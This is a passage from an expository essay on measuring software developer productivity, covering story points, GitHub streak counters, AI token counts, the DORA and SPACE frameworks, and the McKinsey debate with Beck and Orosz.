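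It isn't clear how many organizations rely on such counts. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 58% of the practitioners surveyed said they used no objective metric for size, productivity or quality. The most common metrics were story points (19%) and velocity (12%), well ahead of function points and lines of code. In another survey, *Is Our Organization Actually Measuring Productivity?* (2023), some respondents said their organizations counted commits or code reviews, but none chose either as a preferred metric.

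### Story points

Story points are a team's own estimates of how big its tasks are. Before a sprint, the team compares each task with past work. If changing the text on a button is one point, the discount feature might be five. The number of points the team finishes per sprint is its velocity. A team with a velocity of 30 and 90 points of work left will need about three sprints.

This forecast works because the same team makes the estimates and does the work. Another team might call the same work 180 points, and its forecast could be just as good. The difference matters only when a manager compares the two teams. Suppose Clara's team finishes 30 points per sprint and another team finishes 45. The second team may be faster, or it may give more points for the same task. Function points at least have an official manual, but story points have no common unit across teams, even if everyone estimates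 honestly.

If the manager tells Clara's team to catch up, the easiest way is to call three-point tasks five-point tasks. The team's velocity then rises from 30 to 50 with no extra work. If the remaining 90 points still have their old estimates, this also ruins the forecast, which falls to less than two sprints when the team really needs three.

Teams can inflate story points without lying. A team that can't decide between three and five points may choose five more often when it knows someone is watching the total. The evidence for such inflation is mostly anecdotal. Inflation is hard to measure because researchers would need tasks that stay the same size while the estimates change.

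### Whether leaders agree with the numbers

If activity counts measure productivity well, they should roughly match the opinions of leaders who know the work. Edson Oliveira and colleagues tested this in 2020 at two organizations, where eight leaders of nine projects ranked their developers by productivity. Rankings based on the amount of code matched the leaders' rankings more closely than rankings based on commit activity did. In interviews, the leaders had a good impression of the code-based metrics and were open to adopting them.

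In *Code and commit metrics of developer productivity*, a review of the study, Wilson (2021) points out that the study compares metrics with perceived rather than actual productivity. The developers who wrote the most code may have achieved the most, or the leaders may have been as impressed by volume as anyone else. Wilson also wonders how the result fits with earlier research in which process metrics, roughly like commit metrics, predicted defects better than code metrics did. The metrics that match leaders' perceptions may therefore not be the best guide to quality.

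The leaders Lima and colleagues interviewed included a department's four project leaders, who had to set a bonus for each of their developers every month. They wanted numbers because they found this slow and subjective and had trouble justifying their decisions. The researchers calculated several metrics for 48 developers over 12 weeks, then showed the results to these four and three other team leaders.

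All seven found it useful to know how many lines each developer had added, changed or deleted, but some wanted to see the counts only alongside other information. Two project leaders couldn't explain why certain developers on their own teams had scored so high. One leader warned that the metric could penalize developers who used modern techniques to solve a problem with less code.

The leaders were more doubtful about a metric that traced each bug to the last developer who had changed the faulty code. Six of the seven noticed that it gave the worst scores to the most experienced people, who had written more of the code and been on the project longer. Someone who didn't know the team could easily have concluded that the senior developers were the most careless.

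These leaders knew the work and still wanted simple metrics, partly because they had to justify their decisions to other people, as Ouchi and Maguire had suggested. Their knowledge was more useful for noticing when a number was misleading. But both studies are small, and neither included leaders without technical knowledge for comparison.

### What developers expect managers to do with the numbers

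For *Summarizing and Measuring Development Activity*, Treude, Figueira Filho and Kulesza surveyed 156 GitHub users about how they would measure a developer's work. Most suggested at least one measure, often a simple count of tasks or commits. But 43 said in some form that development activity is impossible to measure, and 11 said that developers could game the measures. One respondent called developers "the most capable people on earth to game any system you create". Another said that a poor developer may close the most tickets, while a good one closes fewer that almost never need reopening.

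More experienced developers rated the metrics lower. On a five-point scale, participants with up to five years of experience rated the number of bugs fixed 3.8 on average, compared with 3.4 among those with six or more years. The less experienced group also rated code complexity (3.7 against 3.2) and lines of code (2.3 against 1.9) higher. This fits the idea that expertise makes people more skeptical of simple metrics, although even the less experienced participants were developers. The participants were also volunteers, and fewer than 8% of those invited responded.

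Google researchers Jaspan and Sadowski write in *No Single Metric Captures Productivity* (2019) that developers worry that metrics will be misinterpreted, "particularly by managers who do not have technical knowledge" of their caveats (quoted in DX's *Measuring developer activity*). They add that high stakes encourage gaming, such as committing unnecessary code to raise a line count. In their experience, managers and colleagues often already know who the low performers are, so the numbers only confirm it and demoralize everyone else. A manager who can't read code might be less sure who the low performers are.

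Developers may overestimate how much managers care about activity. In *How Developers and Managers Define and Trade Productivity for Quality* (2021), developers expected their managers to define productivity by activity, such as how much code they checked in and how many bugs they fixed. The managers were more likely to define it by performance. But managers might still look at activity when they have to write a review, and developers who expect this have a reason to keep their counts high.

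Some tools combine several activity counts into one score. An essay published by LeadDev describes a metric called "Impact", which is based on factors such as the number of files a developer changed and how much of the code was new. Its author has seen many companies try it and says developers almost always hate it. The shop's owner could easily assume from the name that the score measures a developer's actual impact, and give the raise to whoever scored highest.

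### GitHub's streak counters

A count can change behavior even when pay doesn't depend on it. Every profile on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, used to show two counters. One showed the developer's current streak, meaning how many days in a row they had made at least one contribution, and the other showed their longest streak. Commits, pull requests and new tickets could all count as contributions. GitHub removed both counters without warning on May 19, 2016.

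Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, used the removal as a natural experiment. Developers hadn't expected it, so a sudden change in their behavior right afterward was probably a response to it. The researchers reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions. They included only people with at least 100 commits and a known location. They needed the location because a streak depends on when midnight falls in the developer's time zone.

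| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of streaks over 14 days | almost 26 days | 22 days |
| Share of those streaks that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with only one contribution, in streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Weekend share of contributions, all developers | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| Weekend share, developers with a streak of 20 days or more | 24.3% | 24.0% |

The first two rows compare streaks that began on Mondays in early 2016 and early 2017. The other rows compare the year before the change with the year after.

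Long streaks became much rarer after the counters were removed, but they were already in long-term decline, and no developers kept their counters to serve as a comparison group. The timing is stronger evidence of an effect, because streaks that began exactly three weeks after the removal were significantly shorter than those that began exactly three weeks before it.

Days with a single contribution suggest that some developers did the minimum to keep a streak alive. These days were most common near the end of long streaks, where they made up more than 40% of days before the change and about 36% after it. Moldon and colleagues doubt that these contributions were very useful, but they didn't measure their quality.

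The effect on weekend work is less certain. The researchers estimated an immediate drop in the weekend share of between 2 and 10 percentage points, depending on whether they looked at one, two or three weeks on each side of the removal. When they repeated the two-week analysis for other weeks of 2016, they found comparable drops in some later weeks but none in earlier ones. Over the whole year, the difference was tiny.

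Developers may also have copied their friends. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had ever had a streak of at least eight days were connected to someone else who had. A year later, the figure was 26.5%. This comparison is weak because the later figure counted only streaks from the previous 12 months, which lowers it whether or not developers copied each other.

The counters may have been good for some people. More than 1,600 developers in the data had signed up for challenges to code for 100 days in a row. Many ended their streaks right after the counters were removed. Others continued without a counter, and many of them stopped almost as soon as they reached day 100. A streak counter might help someone learning to program by reminding them to practice.

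GitHub attached no reward to the counters, so in Austin's terms they look like informational measurement. But profiles are public, and hiring managers sometimes look at them, so a long streak could have helped someone in the job market. GitHub kept a calendar that shows each day's activity in color, so visitors could still have worked out someone's current streak by counting the squares, but apparently this was not the same as seeing the number.

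### Counting AI tokens

In 2026, AI use became a measure of activity. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies usually charge by the token. An employer can therefore see from its usage records how many tokens each engineer has used. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many as possible, often to look productive.

Amazon is the clearest case. It shut down an internal AI leaderboard over tokenmaxxing, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). In October, the company revised its guidance for software engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon told them to embrace AI but also to recognize when it doesn't help. The company also called token use and the amount of generated code deeply flawed measures of a team's success in the guidance, according to *Amazon met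 en garde ses ingénieurs*.

EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) reports that Amazon still considers token use, adoption and code activity useful signals. But the company warned that turning them into targets may add cost or complexity, and asked engineers to judge AI by its results for customers, the business and the team.

The leaderboard's closure and the new guidance are well documented, but they don't show how many engineers wasted tokens on purpose. The closure also isn't evidence that anyone lost a raise for using too little AI, since a leaderboard is not a performance review.

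Rewarding token use is strange because tokens are an input that the employer pays for. Suppose tokens cost the shop $10 per million, and Tom asks a coding agent to repair the refund form. The agent uses 300,000 tokens, which cost $3. If he instead has five agents attempt the same repair and discards four of the results, he uses 1.5 million tokens, which cost $15. The shop gets one repaired form either way, but Tom's measured AI use is five times as high with five agents. Extra attempts can be worth paying for if the first is likely to fail, but a token count doesn't distinguish useful attempts from wasteful ones.

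Economists such as Prendergast and Raith recommend paying for inputs in some situations where results are hard to measure. But the input they mean is the worker's own effort, which is a burden on the worker. Tom can use AI tokens with little effort by leaving agents running overnight at the owner's expense.

A token count is useful for planning a budget. If a team has used no tokens at all, a manager might ask whether its members have access to the tools or need training. A company that wants people to try AI might accept some wasted tokens at first.

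Amazon has plenty of people who can judge code, so lack of expertise is probably not the main reason for its leaderboard. But it also has far too many engineers for any executive to follow, and token totals are easy to add up and compare. Expertise may have helped Amazon see the problem, since Terk Terkowitz, who wrote the revised guidance, is one of its distinguished engineers. But engineers who know their token use is still a "signal" may keep it high just in case, much as some GitHub users kept up their streaks.

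## Measuring delivery: the DORA metrics

Commits and tokens show that programmers are busy, but customers get nothing until the team releases the software. The best-known metrics for releasing software come from DORA (originally DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program that Google Cloud has owned since 2018. DevOps is an approach in which the people who write software work closely with the people who keep it running. DORA's metrics cover how quickly a team's changes reach customers and how often those changes cause problems.

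### The five measures

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, defines the current metrics in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Three measure throughput, or how many changes get through, and two measure instability, or how badly releases go.

Suppose the shop's team deploys once on each of a month's 20 working days, with one change per deployment. Twelve changes take one day each to go from commit to production, the live version that customers use. Six take two days, and two take 14 days because nobody reviews them. One deployment breaks the checkout, and the team restores the old version after 30 minutes. Another stops the confirmation emails, but nobody notices for five hours, and the repair then takes 30 minutes. Three of the 20 deployments are unplanned fixes for faults that customers reported, such as the refund form paying back the wrong amount.

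| Metric | Definition | The shop's team |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to running it in production | Median 1 day, mean 2.6 days |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them | 20 a month |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and needs immediate intervention | 3 hours on average |
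| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and result from an incident in production | 3 of 20, or 15% |

The team has to choose how to calculate these numbers. If it counts from when someone notices a failure, its average recovery time drops from three hours to 30 minutes. The problem with code review is visible in the mean lead time but not in the median.

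DORA added the rework rate in 2024. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) explains that this metric captures defects that reach customers without causing an immediate failure. The change fail rate missed the wrong refunds, for example, because nobody had to rush to undo the deployment that caused them.

### How the research works

DORA's research grew out of a marketing project. According to a talk published by IT Revolution, Alanna Brown, who worked in marketing at the software company Puppet Labs, ran a small DevOps survey in 2011. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim later turned the survey into a research program.

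The researchers publicly invited people who work in technology to take part, including for the most recent survey, reported in *Get better at getting better* (Harvey and Park, 2025). Nearly 5,000 people responded to that survey. Respondents estimated their team's delivery metrics by choosing from ranges, such as a change failure rate between 8% and 16%. They also answered questions about their working methods, their well-being and how well their organization was doing.

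The researchers then analyzed the responses in two main ways. Cluster analysis sorts respondents into groups with similar answers, so people who report frequent deployments and few failures end up in the same group. Other statistical models estimate whether people who report better delivery also report better results for their organization, such as higher profits or more satisfied customers.

The book *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, combined more than 23,000 responses from the 2014 to 2017 surveys. According to a summary by Bruneaux, an analyst at DX, its most influential finding was that elite performers on the metrics were about twice as likely to reach their organization's performance targets. The book also reported that speed and stability went together. In 2017 the high performers deployed 46 times as often as the low performers, and their changes were a fifth as likely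 to fail.

The book also reports that teams needing approval from an outside manager or committee before a release were slower, but their changes failed no less often. This may be because an outsider who doesn't know the code can delay a bad change but can't recognize it.

### What the surveys can show

The *Accelerate* surveys are good evidence against the idea that frequent releases must be reckless, since many respondents reported both speed and stability. They are much weaker evidence that a company would make more money by deploying more often. A profitable company can afford better tools and more experienced developers, which would improve its delivery metrics even if delivery had no effect on profits. Each respondent also answers questions about both delivery and the organization, and someone who likes their employer may be generous on both. Since respondents volunteer, people interested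 in DevOps are probably overrepresented.

Harvey writes that the metrics "predict" better organizational performance. In statistics, "predict" can mean only that one thing helps estimate another, but an executive could easily read it as a promise.

Speed and stability also don't always go together. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) divides respondents into seven groups. The two groups that perform best on delivery, which together include 40% of respondents, are good at both. But the "stable and methodical" group, with 15%, does valuable work on stable systems at a slow pace. The report calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, and cites the "high impact, low cadence" group as a warning about speed without stability. But two pages earlier, it describes the same group as having low throughput, so the group can't be an example of the dangers of speed.

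DORA also has commercial ties. Google Cloud sells services for running software, and Swarmia, a leading sponsor of the 2025 report, sells a product that tracks DORA metrics, according to DORA's *Sponsors* page. Both companies benefit if executives believe that delivery metrics matter, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Survey answers and system records

A respondent may not know how often her team's changes fail. The survey is anonymous, as Harvey explained in an interview with GOTO, so nobody can compare her answer with her company's records. No large published study seems to have checked whether survey answers match company records.

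Developers can misjudge their own speed. DORA's own 2025 report cites an experiment by the research group METR in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. People can probably remember whether their team deploys daily or monthly more easily than they can judge how much faster they are working, and the wide answer ranges help. The failure rate seems harder to estimate because it requires counting both failures and deployments.

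*A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges* (2019) reports that Forsgren and the software researcher Mik Kersten recommend using both system records and surveys. Systems can supply data continuously, but combining data from several tools is difficult. Surveys can reveal things no tool records, such as burnout, and can help find errors in the automatic data.

In 2021, Marc Sallin and colleagues studied whether software could measure the original four metrics automatically. They found no earlier scientific work on the question, according to *On the Need to Monitor Continuous Integration Practices* (2024), and tried automated measurement with a Scrum team of ten people. The team found the results valuable, but a trial with one team can't show that automatic figures are accurate elsewhere. Researchers later automated versions of the metrics for public code repositories and for an industrial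 system.

The main difficulty is that tools record events that only resemble the ones DORA defines. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (2026), which uses data from automated builds, avoids counting a failed build as a failed change. A build can fail because a test caught a bug before release, so counting it as a failed change would penalize a team for testing well. The shop's owner would see only a percentage on a dashboard and wouldn't know whether it measured failed builds or failed changes.

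In response to concerns about precision, Harvey says that exact data may not be worth the initial cost and that teams can start with a conversation or a short questionnaire. This is reasonable for a team that wants to improve, because its members usually know whether releases are getting slower. But it doesn't help an outside evaluator much, because she would have to take the team's word.

### Definitions and tiers that changed

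The metrics have also changed over the years. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, describes the main steps:

- In 2014 the change fail rate didn't correlate well enough with the other metrics, so DORA left it out of its definition of performance. It was back in 2015.
- In 2023 DORA redefined recovery time to cover only failures caused by a change. The older version, "mean time to recover", also included things like a power cut at a data center.
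- In 2024 it added the rework rate and regrouped the metrics. Recovery time, which had been a measure of stability, now counts toward throughput.

Each change had a sensible reason, but a company that still uses the 2018 definitions can't directly compare its numbers with the latest results.

For years DORA also sorted respondents into tiers from "low" to "elite". It based the tiers on each year's answers, so the boundaries could move even if a team's performance stayed the same. The labels could also mislead. In 2024 the "high" tier had a change fail rate of 20%, twice that of the "medium" tier, because DORA had decided to rank the faster group above the more stable one. A bank might well have preferred the opposite order.

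The 2025 report replaced the tiers with the seven groups, which also reflect burnout, friction at work and product quality. This partly answers the common criticism, made for example in *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (2026), that the metrics show how a team is performing but not why. DORA agrees, and its report says that technical debt, bureaucracy and burnout can all cause infrequent deployments, and that the metrics alone don't show which one is responsible.

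The new groups have also drawn criticism. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) found the added measures "squishy" and hard to track over time, partly because the groups change from year to year. A manager could present "elite" as a target for the next year, but it is less clear what she should do with "pragmatic performers".

### Why the metrics suit a non-expert

The shop's owner could read all five metrics without help. Much of the data comes from tools the team already uses, and Harvey writes that the metrics work for any application, whatever its technology. They also sound like business results. Someone who has never seen code can understand "We release every day and one release in ten goes wrong."

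The DORA metrics are popular in boardrooms. After the *Financial Times* covered them, Harvey called delivery performance a "board-level concern" in *DORA 2025*. Circei (2026) writes in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that every vice president of engineering has been asked about the metrics in a board meeting. He heads a company that sells such measurements, but his claim is consistent with Forrester's finding that executives favor them more than developers do.

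The appeal of the DORA metrics is partly justified. A failed deployment can cost the shop sales, whereas 700 extra lines of code may not matter. A shop that can release a change in a day can also react faster when a competitor cuts its prices. An owner would learn far more from the DORA metrics than from a line count.

An evaluator may also read too much into these metrics. *DORA Metrics*, a guide from the development-tools company GitLab, says that instability metrics measure "code quality and resilience". Someone who can't inspect the code could reasonably conclude that a low failure rate means the code is good.

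### What a good score leaves out

Suppose Clara and Tom each release their version of the discount feature on the same day, one day after committing it, and neither release fails. They get identical scores on all five metrics, although Tom's version has the price calculation in five places.

The metrics might not show much of the difference later either. When the shop changes its pricing rules, a developer may need a week to find and understand Tom's copies. But lead time starts at the commit, so if she commits at the end of that week and the team releases her work the next day, her lead time is one day. Only a mistake, such as the wrong refunds, would raise the rework rate. The metrics record some of the damage from hard-to-change code, but they can miss most of the extra work.

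The DORA metrics also don't show whether anyone wanted discount codes. A team could release a useless feature every day without a failure and score better than one that releases something customers love once a month. Insecure password storage wouldn't count against a team until someone discovered it and the team had to deploy a fix.

DORA doesn't claim that the five metrics cover all of this, and it asks about product performance and code quality separately in its surveys. An evaluator who uses only the five metrics leaves out what those survey questions cover.

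### Raising the score without improving delivery

Every one of the metrics leaves room for gaming:

- **Deployment frequency:** Tom could release five spelling corrections separately.
- **Lead time:** He could keep his work on his own computer and commit it just before release.
- **Recovery time:** The team could record the start of a failure late, or declare it over early.
- **Change fail rate:** The team could call a broken page a "known issue" and not record a failure.
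- **Rework rate:** It could put a bug fix on next week's plan, so that the deployment no longer counts as unplanned.

Teams can split work for good reasons as well as to game the metric. DORA recommends small changes because they are easier to review and undo. Clara might release the form for creating codes first and the checkout field two days later, which would make each release safer. On a dashboard, her two deployments would look the same as two spelling corrections.

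Harvey advises teams to use several metrics that pull against one another, so that nobody can raise one without hurting another. This helps against someone who rushes out bad code, since failures would rise along with deployments. It helps less against padding. If the shop's team adds 20 trivial deployments to its month, each an hour from commit to production, and none of them fails, the results change as follows:

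| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 20 | 40 |
| Median lead time | 1 day | about half a day |
| Change fail rate | 10% | 5% |
| Rework rate | 15% | 7.5% |
| Average recovery time | 3 hours | 3 hours |

Four of the five metrics improve and none gets worse, but customers still experience the same two failures and three faults. An evaluator can catch this without reading code by also counting the failures and asking what the extra releases were for.

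There are few documented cases of teams gaming DORA metrics, so it is hard to say how common gaming is. Forsgren and Kersten warned that data collection becomes unreliable if managers use the results to punish teams. Austin described the same problem with motivational measurement, and it applies to surveys as well as records.

### DORA's warnings

Harvey warns against turning the metrics into goals, such as by ordering that every application deploy several times a day by the end of the year. He also advises teams not to compete with one another, because the aim is to improve on their own past results. Comparing a mobile app with a mainframe system may be misleading because the two can differ so much, and even averaging the metrics across teams can be a problem.

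The DORA metrics measure an application or service, so they are a poor way to judge individuals. If Clara's change waits 14 days because nobody reviews it, the lead time reflects the whole team's habits. If she spends the week reviewing other people's changes, she improves the team's lead time without deploying anything herself.

DORA has not always made this advice easy to follow. A label like "elite" encourages teams to compete, and the program still offers an online Quick Check, which it updated in April 2026 so that teams can compare themselves with the industry. Harvey said on a podcast by the software company Cortex that he now prefers to talk about elite improvement instead of elite performance. Companies that sell tools also have reasons to encourage targets. Atlassian, for instance, describes the metrics as a baseline for setting goals.

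The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends discussing the metrics in a team's regular review meetings, which it often finds more effective than detailed tracking tools. In an example from DORA's 2025 report, a team notices that its lead time is rising, looks at its records and finds that code reviews have slowed. The members agree to make smaller changes and prioritize reviews, then check the figures again a month later. The shop's owner could notice the rising lead time, but she would need the team, who know the work, to find the cause.

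### AI adoption in the 2024 and 2025 surveys

DORA's surveys also became a prominent source of evidence on how AI affects delivery. In 2024 its researchers estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. Many people found this surprising because developers also reported being more productive. DORA suspected that developers using AI could easily write more code, which made their changes larger and riskier.

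In 2025 the relationship between AI adoption and throughput turned positive, but adoption was still associated with higher instability. The researchers suggested that people had learned to use AI better and that the tools had improved. They acknowledged that they couldn't tell from their survey why throughput had recovered but stability hadn't.

The two years are not directly comparable. Harvey told TechTarget that DORA measured the outcomes differently in 2025, and that the improvement was real but not huge. The 2025 measure of AI adoption also combined how much people relied on AI, how often they used it and how much they trusted its output. People who trust AI will probably rate the code it helps write more highly, so the positive link with self-reported code quality is hard to interpret. The rise in instability is somewhat more convincing, because enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to make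 people report more failures.

Whether the extra instability matters is open to debate. A writer at The Agile Admin suggests that some additional failures may be worth it financially if a company ships much more. DORA tested a related idea, that instability does less harm when AI helps teams fix problems quickly, and found no evidence for it. Instability was still associated with more burnout and worse product performance.

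These findings mostly describe AI assistants from before coding agents became common. DORA conducted the survey in June and July 2025, when 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode.

### Evidence from 2026

In December 2025, DORA (2025) told readers to wait for the next survey. In September 2026, according to Circei, it announced that it would not run a survey or publish an annual report that year. It wanted to move faster than a yearly survey allows and had been doing more interviews and observation. Circei considers the decision defensible, partly because self-reports have been a weak source on AI and productivity, but he regrets losing a benchmark that didn't come from a vendor.

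DORA published a report on the financial return from AI in May 2026. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes it as a J-curve, in which productivity dips for one to three months before it rises. 7ynk3r's *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) cites more alarming figures from it: incidents per pull request up 242%, monthly incidents up nearly 60%, and a change failure rate that rises from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. The first two can't both describe the same teams over the same period unless the number of pull requests fell by more than half, which would be odd when AI is supposed to increase output. They probably come from different samples or averages, so neither is a safe estimate for a particular team.

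The rise from 5% to 6% can mean a much larger increase in the number of failures if a team also deploys more often. A team that goes from 100 deployments a month to 200 would go from five failures to 12. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports similar growth in code changes at the company, which reviewed its quality and reliability controls in response.

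System data suggest that such growth is uneven. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, analyzed more than 28 million automated workflows for CircleCI, a company that runs such workflows to build, test and release code. Average throughput rose by 59%, but almost all of the increase went to the top teams, and fewer teams were managing to turn their extra code into software that reached customers. Code review may be one reason. Among 415 practitioners surveyed by Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Fast and Spurious*, frequent AI users reported finishing tasks faster but also a heavier code review burden. An owner who measured only how fast her programmers wrote code would miss this delay, which change lead time includes.

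## Combining several measures with expert judgement

A team can do well on all five DORA metrics and still be exhausted or be writing code that will be hard to maintain. An obvious remedy is to measure several aspects of the work at once. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021), by Nicole Forsgren, Margaret-Anne Storey and colleagues, proposed the best-known framework for doing this, called SPACE. Forsgren had already helped to build DORA's research program. Storey told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that SPACE was meant to change how people think and talk about productivity.

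### The five dimensions of SPACE

The name is an acronym:

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How fulfilled and healthy developers are | Surveys about burnout or tools |
| Performance | What the work achieves | Reliability, customer retention |
| Activity | How much people do | Commits, code reviews |
| Communication and collaboration | How people work together | Quality of reviews, time for a newcomer to settle in |
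| Efficiency and flow | How smoothly work progresses | Interruptions, handoffs between teams |

Forsgren and colleagues reject any single number partly because the same number can have opposite causes. Activity may rise because the team has better tools or because developers are working evenings to make up for bad planning. The dimensions can also conflict. If Clara turns off her notifications to concentrate, she will probably write more code, but Tom may wait all day for her to review his.

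"The SPACE of Developer Productivity" recommends using several metrics from at least three dimensions of productivity, including at least one based on people's perceptions, such as a survey. A manager who already counts commits gains little by adding pull requests and coding time, because all three measure activity. The paper also advises companies to report only anonymous results for whole teams, so the shop's owner couldn't use the metrics to choose between Clara and Tom.

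Researchers have partly followed this advice. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of AI assistants published up to the end of 2024. About 90% of the studies covered two or more SPACE dimensions, but only 15% covered more than three.

### Why someone still has to weigh the measures

Baker's model shows both what a second measure can add and what the owner needs to know to benefit from it. As before, features and maintainability are equally valuable, so the true value is (1, 1). Suppose the owner has the feature count, (1, 0), and the measure that rewards shortcuts, (1, −0.5). She could combine them in different ways:

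| Combination | Resulting measure | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Feature count alone | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | (1, −0.25) | about 0.26 |
| 3 × feature count − 2 × the other measure | (1, 1) | 1 |

Averaging the two, which seems fair, makes things worse than using the feature count alone. But the right weights turn two flawed measures into a perfect one. This works because the measures differ only in how they respond to shortcuts, so the gap between them shows how many shortcuts Tom took. To use it, the owner would have to deduct pay for a number that looks like progress, and she would do that only if she understood what the number measures. A second copy of the feature count would add nothing, whatever weight she gave it. (The example also ignores luck, which large weights would magnify.)

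SPACE doesn't specify how much weight to give each measure. If customer satisfaction rises a little while burnout rises a lot, someone has to decide whether the quarter went well, and for most technical trade-offs that person needs to understand the work.

A survey can avoid some of these problems. The owner can ask the developers who inherited Tom's code to rate how hard it is to change, and get a number she can understand that reflects their expert judgment. This is probably the most useful SPACE measure for her, but it is also easy to corrupt, as Facebook discovered.

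In a 2023 article with Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, the programmer Kent Beck describes how the use of developer surveys changed at Facebook, where he worked. For about a year, the surveys gave useful feedback on how developers felt. Then people combined the answers into one score so they could follow trends. Later the score appeared in performance reviews, and eventually raising it from, say, 4.2 to 4.5 became a goal. According to Beck and Orosz, managers then offered developers good reviews in exchange for top scores, and directors cut teams that scored poorly. This is one person's recollection, but it is a good example of informational measurement becoming motivational measurement without anyone planning it.

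### McKinsey's case for measuring individuals

Beck and Orosz were responding to an article by the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey's *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* challenges the belief that only trained engineers can assess other engineers. It argues that most companies now depend on software, so their leaders need to know whether they are using their engineers well. It recommends keeping the DORA and SPACE metrics and adding several of its own:

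- **Inner and outer loop time:** how much time developers spend on coding, building and testing their own piece of the product, compared with chores such as integration and release. McKinsey says top technology companies aim for up to 70% in the inner loop.
- **Developer Velocity Index:** a survey that compares a company's tools and working practices with those of its peers.
- **Contribution analysis:** how much each person contributes to the team's task list, adjusted by a proprietary algorithm.
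- **Talent capability score:** a summary of the skills in the organization.

McKinsey reports that nearly 20 companies have used the approach. The early results include 20% to 30% fewer defects reported by customers and a 60-percentage-point improvement in customer satisfaction ratings. But McKinsey doesn't describe a comparison group, and it sells this kind of advice. Companies that hire consultants to improve their engineering are probably changing other things too.

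The article is more cautious than its title. It warns that counting lines or commits invites gaming, and it says executives who aren't engineers will need a primer on how software development works. Its examples still show how much depends on interpretation. One company found that its most talented developers were spending "excessive time" on design sessions and on coordination between teams, so it changed their roles to let them code more. The time data couldn't show whether this was a good decision. It would have been a bad one if those sessions were where somebody noticed that five teams were about to write the same price calculation.

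### Beck and Orosz's reply

Beck and Orosz call McKinsey's thinking "absurdly naive", but they take the executives' question seriously. Beck remembers a meeting where a sales leader reported that his team had a target of $600,000 and had sold $520,000. He explained the miss, and anyone could ask which salespeople were below their quota. The engineering leaders then reported that they had shipped Feature A and were slightly behind on some technical debt. When someone asked about delays, they gave answers that people outside engineering didn't really understand.

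A chief executive who has just heard both reports may reasonably wonder why the department that probably costs more can't answer the same questions. In this account, executives want numbers partly because they lack expertise and partly because different departments have to account for themselves in the same meetings. The second reason would hold even if the chief executive could program.

Beck and Orosz divide the work into four stages. For the shop's discount codes, they would be:

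- **Effort:** Clara plans and writes the feature.
- **Output:** the shop now has working discount codes.
- **Outcome:** customers behave differently, for instance by abandoning fewer baskets.
- **Impact:** the shop earns more money.

Effort and output, the early stages of software work, are easier to measure and to attribute to one person than later stages, but also easier to game. Measuring profit keeps everyone working toward the same goal, but nobody can tell how much of the profit came from any one person. Beck and Orosz say four of McKinsey's five new metrics measure effort or output. They recommend measuring later stages, for example by asking each team to please a customer at least once a week or to deliver a business result it has committed to. A configuration change that saves $2 million a year should then count for more than five months of engineering that saves $500,000.

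The distinction is useful, though they don't always apply it strictly. They classify all the original DORA metrics as outcomes or impact, but a team can deploy features no customer uses every day of the week. They also count filled positions as a recruiter's impact, although the median new worker left after 99 days in the firms Hoffman and colleagues studied. Their prediction that McKinsey's framework will do "far more harm than good" rests on experience, and they have no more controlled evidence than McKinsey does.

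The two sides agree on a lot, including the value of DORA and SPACE and the danger of counting commits. They mainly disagree about whether to measure what individuals do.

Managers closer to the work may not want activity counts as much as developers fear. In the 2021 study that Storey co-wrote, managers were more likely to think of performance. If a company puts both kinds of number on a dashboard without discussing this, Tom may work on his commit count while his manager looks at customer retention.

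### How well experts agree about code

Beck and Orosz say that a hands-on manager can immediately name her best and worst performers. The engineer Charity Majors makes a similar case in her blog post *Questionable Advice*. She once worked for an owner with little technical judgment, who judged people by how many tasks they closed each day. She became a "ticket-closing machine" that grabbed the easy ones and sometimes closed the same ticket repeatedly, which delighted her boss. She concludes that managers need to be technical and should compare their assessments with one another and look for their own biases.

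Comparing judgements may matter as much as technical skill, because experts who judge the same code separately often disagree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews*, asked ten Java experts, each with more than ten years of experience, seven questions about each of 70 commits. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if ratings differ only because the commits do and close to 0 if the raters' disagreements obscure the differences between commits.

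| Question | Average of ten experts | One expert | Model's correlation with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Hours including debugging and testing | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Author's experience | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
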